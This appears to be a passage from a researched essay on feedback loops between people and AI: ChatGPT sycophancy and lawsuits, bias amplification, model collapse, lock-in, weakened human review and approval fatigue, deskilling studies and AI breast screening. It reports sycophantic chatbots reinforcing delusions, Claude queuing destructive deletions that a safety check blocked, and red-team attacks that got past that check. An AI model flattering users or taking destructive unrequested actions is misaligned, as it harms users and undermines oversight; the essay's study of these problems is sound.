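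The episode is only partial evidence of a feedback loop. It shows approval pushing a model towards flattery in one round, but not how much that flattery would have strengthened approval in the next. A comment by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hints at a longer trend. He wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included the March version that the company had just restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the flattery that users found absurd but left the milder kind in place.

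### Engagement and safety after the rollback

OpenAI promised to change its training and its release process. It would add tests for sycophancy and block a launch over behaviour problems, even if it could not measure them perfectly and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when people come to regret having been flattered, but it will help less when they never discover that the flattering answer was wrong, as may happen when someone ends a friendship on a chatbot's advice.

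Blocking a launch also has a commercial cost. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success for the ChatGPT team. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return to a product they find useful. This is partly right, but OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already run a study that surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more, but either way frequent use is not good evidence that a person is benefiting.

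In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a new default model that was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. The watchdog group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend.

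In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange", an urgent internal alert. He cited competitive pressure and wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose the chatbot's personality, with "friendly" among the options. These events show that the company was still under pressure to please people after the rollback, but they don't prove that it made its models more sycophantic to reach its target, because a faster or more accurate chatbot can attract users too.

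Research published in 2026 still finds sycophancy widespread. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, an article on chatbots and mental health, highlights Cheng and colleagues' measurements on eleven models as direct support for treating sycophancy as a safety problem with psychological and social effects. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, the chatbot that left people surer of wrong guesses ran on GPT-5.1, released after OpenAI had promised to reduce sycophancy. Developers may find it easier to train away gushing praise than the chatbot's less obvious habit of choosing evidence that suits the user. Both studies compare models with people or with other ways of choosing examples, so neither shows whether sycophancy is rising or falling across model generations.

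### The state lawsuits

Rollbacks and retraining depend on the developer noticing a problem and deciding to fix it. Lawsuits can correct a company's behaviour from outside by making it pay for harm that its users would otherwise bear.

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The state argues that the company built ChatGPT to act as a friend or even a romantic partner to maximise engagement and subscription revenue, according to Shanley's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued. They allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that it then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violent attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT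 Harms Teens*, 2026). Texas sued the same month over a chatbot that it called addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

The states still have to prove these allegations. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states coordinated their action, used the same outside lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. The eight complaints therefore don't amount to eight independent investigations. An inquiry led by New York and California could produce better evidence about the approval loop. New York has subpoenaed documents on user engagement and retention, among other subjects, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

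The states also claim that the harm was foreseeable, and some former staff agree. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. The companion app Replika was using the technology at the time, and many of its customers had fallen in love with their chatbots. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

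OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that many competitors lack them. It added that no system can be perfect and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. The company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and all the incidents in the complaints may predate it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states doubt that the current product is any safer. In October, Common Sense Media said some of the teenage version's protections did not work as intended.

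Legal action can change a product, as when Meta agreed in August 2026 to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. But lawsuits are slow compared with the feedback loop they are meant to correct. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update within days, whereas the eight states sued almost eighteen months later, when GPT-4o was no longer the default model. Such lawsuits can compensate victims and make companies more cautious about future releases, but they cannot stop a bad update while people are using it. They also work best when somebody has suffered an obvious injury, and a small shift in the judgement of millions of people gives nobody much reason to sue.

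### Bias that passes from people to a model and back

Such shifts could also arise from a loop in which models learn from people's judgements and people then learn from the models. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested one pass of this loop in experiments with 1,401 participants in total.

The first experiment had three stages:

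1. Fifty people each looked at 100 groups of twelve faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on those 5,000 answers. When they tested it on new groups of faces, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.
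3. Fifty new people did the task alone and then with the model. For each group of faces they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could change their mind.

When they worked alone, the new participants were unbiased, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. When they worked with the model, their first answers, given before they saw the model's answer for that group, became steadily more biased, reaching 61% "more sad" in the last of six blocks of 50 trials. The participants had therefore learned the bias rather than just copying the model's answers.

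The model enlarged the bias because its training data were noisy. If a coin lands heads 53% of the time, someone who guesses heads on 53% of throws will be right about 50.2% of the time, but someone who always guesses heads will be right 53% of the time. Without other information, the most accurate strategy is always to give the more common answer, which turns a slight imbalance into a total one. The human answers about the faces were only 63% accurate, so the model could similarly predict them better by leaning towards the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot checked this explanation by training the model on other labels. When the labels were correct except for 3% switched to create a small bias, the model reproduced the 3-point bias without enlarging it. When the labels were random but 53% were "more sad", it called every group of faces sad.

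Glickman and Sharot also replaced the model with people. A second group of participants saw the first group's answers, then judged new faces and said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly more than the first group. A third group saw the second group's answers and showed no significant increase in bias. The model was also more biased than the people who replaced it, so this comparison alone does not show that people are more easily influenced by a machine than by other people. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two further versions in which they mislabelled the source of the answers.

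| Source of the answers | Label given to participants | Participants' own "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% in the first block, 61.4% in the last |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% in the first block, 55.3% in the last |
| People | AI | 49.0% in the first block, 54.6% in the last |
| People | Another person | 51.5% on average, with no significant rise |

Both the content of the answers and their label, as coming from an AI or a person, mattered. The label had an especially large effect on how often people changed their answer after a disagreement. When they believed an AI disagreed with them, they changed it about a third of the time, whether the answers actually came from the AI or from people. When they believed a person disagreed with them, they changed it 17% of the time if the answers came from the AI and 11% if they came from people.

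These figures allow a rough estimate of the loop gain. The original human bias was about 3 points above an even split. After one pass through the model, the bias was 6 points averaged over all six blocks, or 11 points in the last block, which implies a gain of between 2 and 4. That is well above 1, but extrapolating far from this result would be unwise. Glickman and Sharot observed only one pass, because they did not train a second model on the last group's answers. The bias in this task also cannot exceed 50 points, and people who worked alone tended to correct themselves with practice. The first group's "more sad" answers fell from 57% in their first block to 52% in later ones.

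In another task, people also took on only a small part of a program's bias. The study asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of a field of dots was moving right, then showed them a simple computer program's estimate. One program overstated the figure by about 25 percentage points. After 30 trials with it, people's own estimates had risen by only about 2 points. In a follow-up, 50 people worked with the biased program for five blocks of trials and ended up with a bias of about 5 points, a fifth of the program's. An accurate program reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally, so they may not have known when to be wary.

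Glickman and Sharot ran a test with a real product, the popular image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose which of six people, of different races and sexes, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%. The researchers do not know how long such effects last.

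### Model collapse

The face experiment used human answers to train one model. Some researchers have worried that quality will decline when developers repeatedly train each new model on the previous one's output. This decline is called model collapse, and it became a well-known concern after work by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024, which Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) cite in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.

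A very simple "model" shows the mechanism. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people and fits a bell curve to them. The researcher then draws 100 imaginary heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. Any sample lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true average, so each fitted curve tends to be slightly too narrow. With samples of 100, the expected variance v, a measure of how spread out the heights are, shrinks by 1% each time:

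v(t+1) = 0.99·v(t)

After 100 generations, only about 37% of the original variance remains. Very tall and very short people disappear first, just as rare facts and unusual styles would disappear first from a language model's training data.

The standard reply is that developers do not have to throw human data away. If half of every sample comes from real people, the long-run equation becomes roughly

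v(t+1) = 0.497·v(t) + 0.497

which settles at about 99% of the original variance. In feedback terms, the human data halve the loop gain and supply a constant push that keeps restoring what the model loses. Smaller amounts of human data still prevent a complete collapse, though more of the variance disappears before the level stabilises.

The reply has held up well so far, even though a bell curve is far simpler than a language model. Leading models have become much more capable since 2024, while machine-written text has spread across the web. The history of model collapse is a good reason not to assume that a feedback loop will grow out of control just because someone has shown it could.

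The reply assumes that the human data are independent of the models. If people have been learning from chatbots, some of what they write repeats the models' output, so mixing in human data restores less variety than the equation predicts.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu and colleagues argue that feedback between models and users could entrench false beliefs across a whole population. Under their "lock-in hypothesis", models learn people's beliefs and repeat them to users with apparent authority. This strengthens the beliefs, which models then learn again in the next round of training.

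In their mathematical model, N − 1 users and one AI all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user regularly makes a new measurement, with some random error, and also hears the AI's estimate, which combines all the users' estimates. Everyone mistakenly treats what they hear as independent evidence. Users do not realise that the AI's estimate already includes their own earlier estimates, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

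How much this matters depends on two weights. Users multiply the AI's stated confidence by λ₂ before adding it to their own, and the AI multiplies each user's confidence by λ₁. One unit of confidence in the AI therefore becomes λ₂ units in each of the N − 1 users, and the AI takes back λ₁ of each. After a round trip the amount that returns is

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Qiu and colleagues prove that if this number, the loop gain, is 1 or less, the group's estimate eventually converges on the truth, and that if it is above 1, the group is certain to settle on something else. Above 1, new measurements add confidence at a steady rate, but the confidence added by repeating old ones grows exponentially. New evidence eventually has almost no influence, and the group is left with whatever its first few measurements happened to suggest. In simulations, the group found the truth with a gain of 0.9, but with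 a gain of 1.1 it became confident of a wrong value in all 15 runs.

With 100 users, weights slightly over 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. If the weights stayed fixed as the group grew, lock-in would seem almost inevitable for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. Suppose the AI gives all its users together a total weight of 0.8, however many there are. The gain is then 0.8 × λ₂, which stays below 1 unless users give the AI at least 1.25 times the weight that its stated confidence warrants. A fixed total also makes sense if the users all got their opinions from the same chatbot, because they are then not independent sources.

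In the model, any belief that isn't exactly right counts as false, so a group that settles on 10.1 when the answer is 10 has locked in a false belief. The theorem guarantees that the group will miss the exact truth and stop learning, but not that the error will be large.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on subjects such as whether population decline is a good thing. Another copy played an expert that read everyone's opinions and announced a combined view. On all four topics, opinions converged towards one end of the scale. In one run, an initially divided group was tightly bunched near one extreme after 200 rounds. But no new evidence entered the discussion, and every participant was a language model. The result illustrates how lock-in might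 happen but gives little idea of how likely it is among people who can look things up or talk to each other.

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. The researchers extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with general ideas near the trunk and specific ones on the outer branches. A set of messages counts as diverse if two concepts picked from it at random are usually far apart in the tree. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If the hypothesis is right, diversity should fall over time, and fall faster when a new version trained on more recent human data replaces an old one.

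| Test on moral, political and religious concepts | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend among messages to GPT-4 | Diversity fell |
| Trend among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo | Diversity rose |
| Change of trend at three version updates | Downward each time |
| Change within individual heavy users after updates | Downward, but could be chance (p = 0.07) |

The results for the version updates fit the hypothesis best, though one of the three depended on how the researchers measured diversity. For individual heavy users, all six measures trended downwards, but only two of the trends were statistically significant. The opposite trends for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo are harder to explain. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but they accept that this does not explain the difference in moral and political concepts.

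Even a clear fall in diversity after each update would not establish the full loop. A new version may be better at certain tasks or steer conversations differently, and people would then change what they type even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. The WildChat data are therefore mainly evidence about how models influence people. The analysis assumes the other half of the loop, in which those changed messages alter the next model. A fall in diversity also need not make people's beliefs less accurate, since people who learn the right answer to a question will agree more.

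Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They also point to forces that work against lock-in, including people's own fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without learning from human opinion. A randomised experiment would give better evidence of how the forces for and against lock-in balance. Outside researchers could recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for only some of them. AI companies are better placed to run such a trial because they control the chatbot and can follow its users for much longer.

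## How reliance on AI at work weakens checking

Feedback loops between people and models also occur in ordinary work. Someone who uses AI to write code or read medical scans should check the result, but this checking can weaken without anyone deciding that it should. The AI's output is usually good, so the person checks less, loses practice and misses errors. Because they notice few errors, they keep trusting the AI and give it more work.

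Worse checking also makes the AI look better. Suppose 5% of an AI's code changes contain a fault. A reviewer who catches 80% of faults finds four in every hundred changes. If the reviewer becomes less careful and catches only 40%, they find two, and may conclude that the AI has become twice as reliable. A balancing loop should correct this, because missed faults cause failures that make people more careful, but it starts only after a fault has done visible damage and somebody has traced the damage to a poor review.

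Three problems can weaken checking, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The reviewer could find the error but accepts the AI's output without enough checking | Have reviewers form their own view first; test them with planted errors |
| Loss of skill | The reviewer looks properly but can no longer recognise the error, or never learned to | Training and regular practice without AI |
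| Review overload | The reviewer is able and willing but has too much to read | Less output, more reviewers or automatic screening |

Training doesn't help a skilled engineer who has a hundred changes to read by the end of the day, and adding reviewers does little if they approve everything.

### More output than people can read

Suppose a team checks 20 code changes a day, of which 5% are faulty. The team catches 80% of the faulty changes, so 0.2 a day get through, or one per five-day week. With AI, the same staff produce 100 changes a day. The fault rate is still 5%, so there are now five faulty changes a day, and each change gets a fifth of the attention. If the catch rate falls to 40%, three faulty changes a day get through, fifteen times as many as before.

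Fifteen times as many faults now get through, because the volume of changes has grown fivefold and the share of faults missed has tripled, from 20% to 60%. Even if checking caught 80% of faults again, one would still get through every day. To get back to 0.2 a day without better checking, the AI would have to make a fault in only one change in 300.

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. These figures don't show how much of the code was faulty or how many faults the company caught. But they do suggest that engineers can't be reading code as they did in 2024, since an hour of daily review would have grown to more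 than 45 hours. Either AI does much of the checking, or much of the code goes unread.

Supervising AI can also be tiring. Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers. Of those who used AI, 14% said that using or overseeing it beyond their cognitive capacity had at some point left them mentally fatigued, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). The researchers call this "brain fry". Among software developers the figure was 18%, the technology news site ITPro reports. According to a summary by Particle News, workers who oversaw AI heavily reported 12% more mental fatigue than those who oversaw it less, and workers with brain fry reported 39% more major errors than those without it.

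A single survey can't show that supervising AI caused the errors, because overworked people may both use more AI tools and make more mistakes. The researchers found that AI can reduce this kind of fatigue when it replaces routine or repetitive tasks, so the effect seems to depend on whether AI takes work away or gives people more to supervise.

### Approving actions without reading them

An agent that writes code also runs commands, some of which can delete files or send data elsewhere. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user to approve each command that could do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people stop paying close attention to what they are approving after enough requests, and calls this "approval fatigue".

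Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe and a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, so they don't agree to everything, but people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety.

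A test with planted commands gives better evidence. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. The company also ran the same commands past "auto mode", an automatic check that blocks actions it classes as risky. The published totals imply this breakdown:

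| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89%. Using both would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the automatic check alone. A second reviewer is most useful when they notice different things from the first, but the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, or about 5%, which is lower than their overall rate.

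Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. This looks like fatigue or habit. Part of the drop could also arise because people who approve requests quickly get through more of them. The testers had less to lose than someone working on their own company's code, so people may do better in real jobs. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to replace the approval requests, which interrupt its customers' work.

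Its data from real use show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands, because users had chosen their own mode and another model graded the harm.

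The automatic check has also stopped serious mistakes inside Anthropic. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The check flagged the commands before they ran. But when Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples designed to get past it, it missed 7% of them even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

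In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default. This removes a human check that was hardly working, but it may create more work for the people who review code. Among business customers who adopted it, auto mode users submit about 25% more pull requests (finished sets of code changes ready for review), and the same colleagues may have to review them all.

### Whether programmers still learn

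Reviewers can find faults only if they have learned what faults look like. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI hinders that learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write complete, correct answers. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

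The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points (Shen and Tamkin give it as 17%), with an effect size of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs. The group without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to fix them alone. AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. However, everyone with AI finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

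How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
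| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The two people who questioned the assistant about its code spent only a few minutes longer than those who had it write everything, and scored more than twice as high. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the programmers who asked more questions may have been keener to learn.

The trial shows that people can learn less of something new when AI does the work, but not that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. It also suggests that employers may struggle to get staff to practise without AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people Shen and Tamkin told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings.

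Other research also finds that AI's effect on skill depends on whether it replaces practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. This correlation doesn't show that the help caused the worse performance, because people who find the puzzles hard may ask for more help.

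*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who also took part in two elite contests. Among newcomers who reached one of those contests, a greater shift towards AI use was associated with better performance without AI. The proposed explanation is that a contest that bans AI selects people who used AI to improve their practice and screens out those who used it to avoid practising. If so, an employer can't judge a programmer's skill from AI-assisted work, but can learn something from a test without AI.

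The extent of these effects across the workforce is unknown. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while data on AI use cover many people but do not show what they have learned. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

Loss of skill among experts would be more worrying, because they check the difficult cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among doctors in only one study. That study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

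Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

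The results on AI-on days make the cause less clear. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, more than on AI-off days but no more than before they had AI. AI normally raises detection rates. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials that found rates of 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. The Polish doctors may have lost skill that the AI only partly replaced, but something else may have lowered detection both with and without AI.

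Workload is one possible explanation. The centres went from 795 examinations to 1,382 in a similar period, because Poland suspended its national screening programme and they took more patients from their waiting lists. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully, which would be review overload rather than loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which might have settled the question. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

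*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies from a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
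|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A loss as large as the central Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely, but a smaller loss is still possible. The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret. Those doctors were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could hide a loss, and some did few examinations in the last phase.

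Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after AI is removed. If so, the Polish doctors had probably become less attentive on days without AI rather than less able. A hospital could then address the problem by changing how doctors alternate between working with and without AI, with less need for retraining.

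### Better averages and worse bad quarters

Reliance on AI can improve the average result and still make the worst results worse, because people who rely on the same model tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), an essay by a Cambridge statistics student entered for the Cambridge–McKinsey Risk Prize, simulates this effect.

The number of mistakes varies more from one quarter to the next if mistakes are correlated. If n decisions each have a probability p of being wrong, and ρ is the average correlation between errors, then

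variance of the number of errors = n·p·(1−p)·(1 + (n−1)·ρ)

Suppose a firm makes 200 decisions a quarter and gets 10% of them wrong, with no correlation between errors. It averages 20 errors a quarter, with a standard deviation of about 4. AI then reduces the error rate to 6.2% but raises the correlation between errors to 0.05. The average falls by 38% to 12.4 errors, while the standard deviation rises to about 11. A quarter with 35 errors used to be 3.5 standard deviations above the average and is now only 2. Even a small correlation matters because every pair of decisions adds to the variance.

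In Hatmi's full simulation, 200 employees adopt AI without safeguards. Average errors fall by 38% and productivity rises by 54%, but worst-case quarterly losses (the 99th percentile, exceeded in only one quarter in a hundred) rise by 56%.

The result depends heavily on the simulation's crises. A crisis occurs in 8% of quarters, when the AI becomes unreliable on more tasks just as an outside shock hits the firm. The 8% is based on the rate of catastrophic failure in IT projects, not on data about AI. Because crises happen much more often than one quarter in a hundred, the worst-case figure falls inside a crisis and mostly reflects the simulation's assumptions about them. If AI failures and outside shocks came at different times, the increase would probably be smaller.

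The simulation also assumes that employees defer to AI more over time. The share who follow its advice rises from 69% to 80% over twenty quarters, while average skill falls. The evidence for deference includes a preprint with 1,372 participants, 79.8% of whom followed the AI's advice even when it was wrong. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 14. At those rates, using the AI improves average accuracy if it is right more than 36% of the time (14 divided by 39), so people can have good reason to rely on an AI even if they also follow its wrong advice.

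The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than the essay suggests. Hatmi writes that colonoscopists' skill did not recover after they lost their AI tool, but the Polish study did not measure recovery. The Norwegian trial did, and found no significant loss. The essay fairly calls the simulation "a stress test, not a forecast". The simulation shows that a manager who looks only at averages could miss a growing danger, but the 56% figure is not an estimate for any real firm.

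The simulation also compares remedies. If employees record their own judgement before they see the AI's, the increase in worst-case losses, adjusted for output, falls from 94% to 39%, but output also falls by about 12%. This helps least where employees are less skilled, because their own judgement may be worse than the AI's even on tasks that the AI does badly. Using several companies' models reduces the extra risk by only about 15%. According to research that Hatmi cites, leading models already share about 60% of their errors, so advice from different models is not fully independent.

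### Why breast screening went better

The strongest evidence that AI can improve checking is a large randomised trial in Sweden, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*The Lancet*, 2026). Two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The software also helped the radiologists interpret the scans.

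The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

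Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, are the best measure of what screening misses. In a trial reported by HealthDay (2026), there were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This 12% reduction could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that screening with AI was no worse.

Results from routine screening are similar. When Denmark's national programme added AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither was a randomised trial, so other differences may have contributed.

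None of these results rules out loss of skill. The Swedish trial measured how well radiologists performed with AI, so it doesn't show how well they would perform if the software failed after years of use. Finding that out would require testing them without it, as the Norwegian trial did with colonoscopists.

Several features of breast screening nevertheless help to explain why checking went better there than it does when people approve an agent's commands. AI reduced the amount of reading without adding scans, whereas a coding agent produces the work that people have to check. The software also directed attention to the scans that most needed it. A radiologist still read every scan, so radiologists stayed in practice. Many of the cancers that screening missed are eventually diagnosed between screenings, as interval cancers. A fault in a program, however, may stay hidden for years, and people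 may never connect it with the person who approved it.

It also helps when people and AI make their judgements independently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, in which AI acted as a third reader. The radiologists did not see its results, which left little room for automation bias. If the AI rated a scan as suspicious enough, the scan went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement outperformed conventional reading.

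AI can also detect what people overlook. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the software gave its highest risk score to 44.5% of the scans from women who later had interval cancers. A second look might have found some of those cancers earlier. But the other 55.5% scored 9 or lower, so under the Swedish system they would have had one human reader instead of two. This saves work, but it is safe only if a second radiologist would find few cancers that the software and the first radiologist both missed.

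An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* typically runs three or four agent sessions at once without approving each action, but he checks the agent's reviews himself when they affect other teams. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

For the team with 100 changes a day, suppose an automatic check catches four of the five faulty ones and directs people to the 20 riskiest changes that remain. If those 20 include the last faulty change 70% of the time, and people catch 80% of the faults they see, 0.44 faults a day get through instead of 3. If people catch only 5% of the faults they see, the rate in Anthropic's test for faults that the automatic check had missed, 0.97 a day get through. The team can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting known faults and counting how many they find. Counting only the faults that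 reviewers report isn't enough, because a low count can mean either good code or poor checking.

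## How competition between developers affects safety

A company whose reviewers can't keep up could slow down until they can. Competition discourages this, because the company alone would lose ground to its rivals, while everyone would share the benefit of safer AI. There may be no benefit at all if a rival continues at full speed and causes the same harm.

Safety monitoring can put a developer at a disadvantage to rivals that skip it. In August 2026 OpenAI extended automatic checks for unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour by its models to far more of its training and testing. The checks add roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The Next Web reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that customers won't be billed for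 this. With a fixed budget, OpenAI can therefore do about a sixth less of this work (1/1.2 is 0.83), while a rival that skips the checks avoids that loss. If the checks stop an agent from breaking into another organisation's website, that organisation gets much of the benefit.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this problem into a mathematical game. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

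1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
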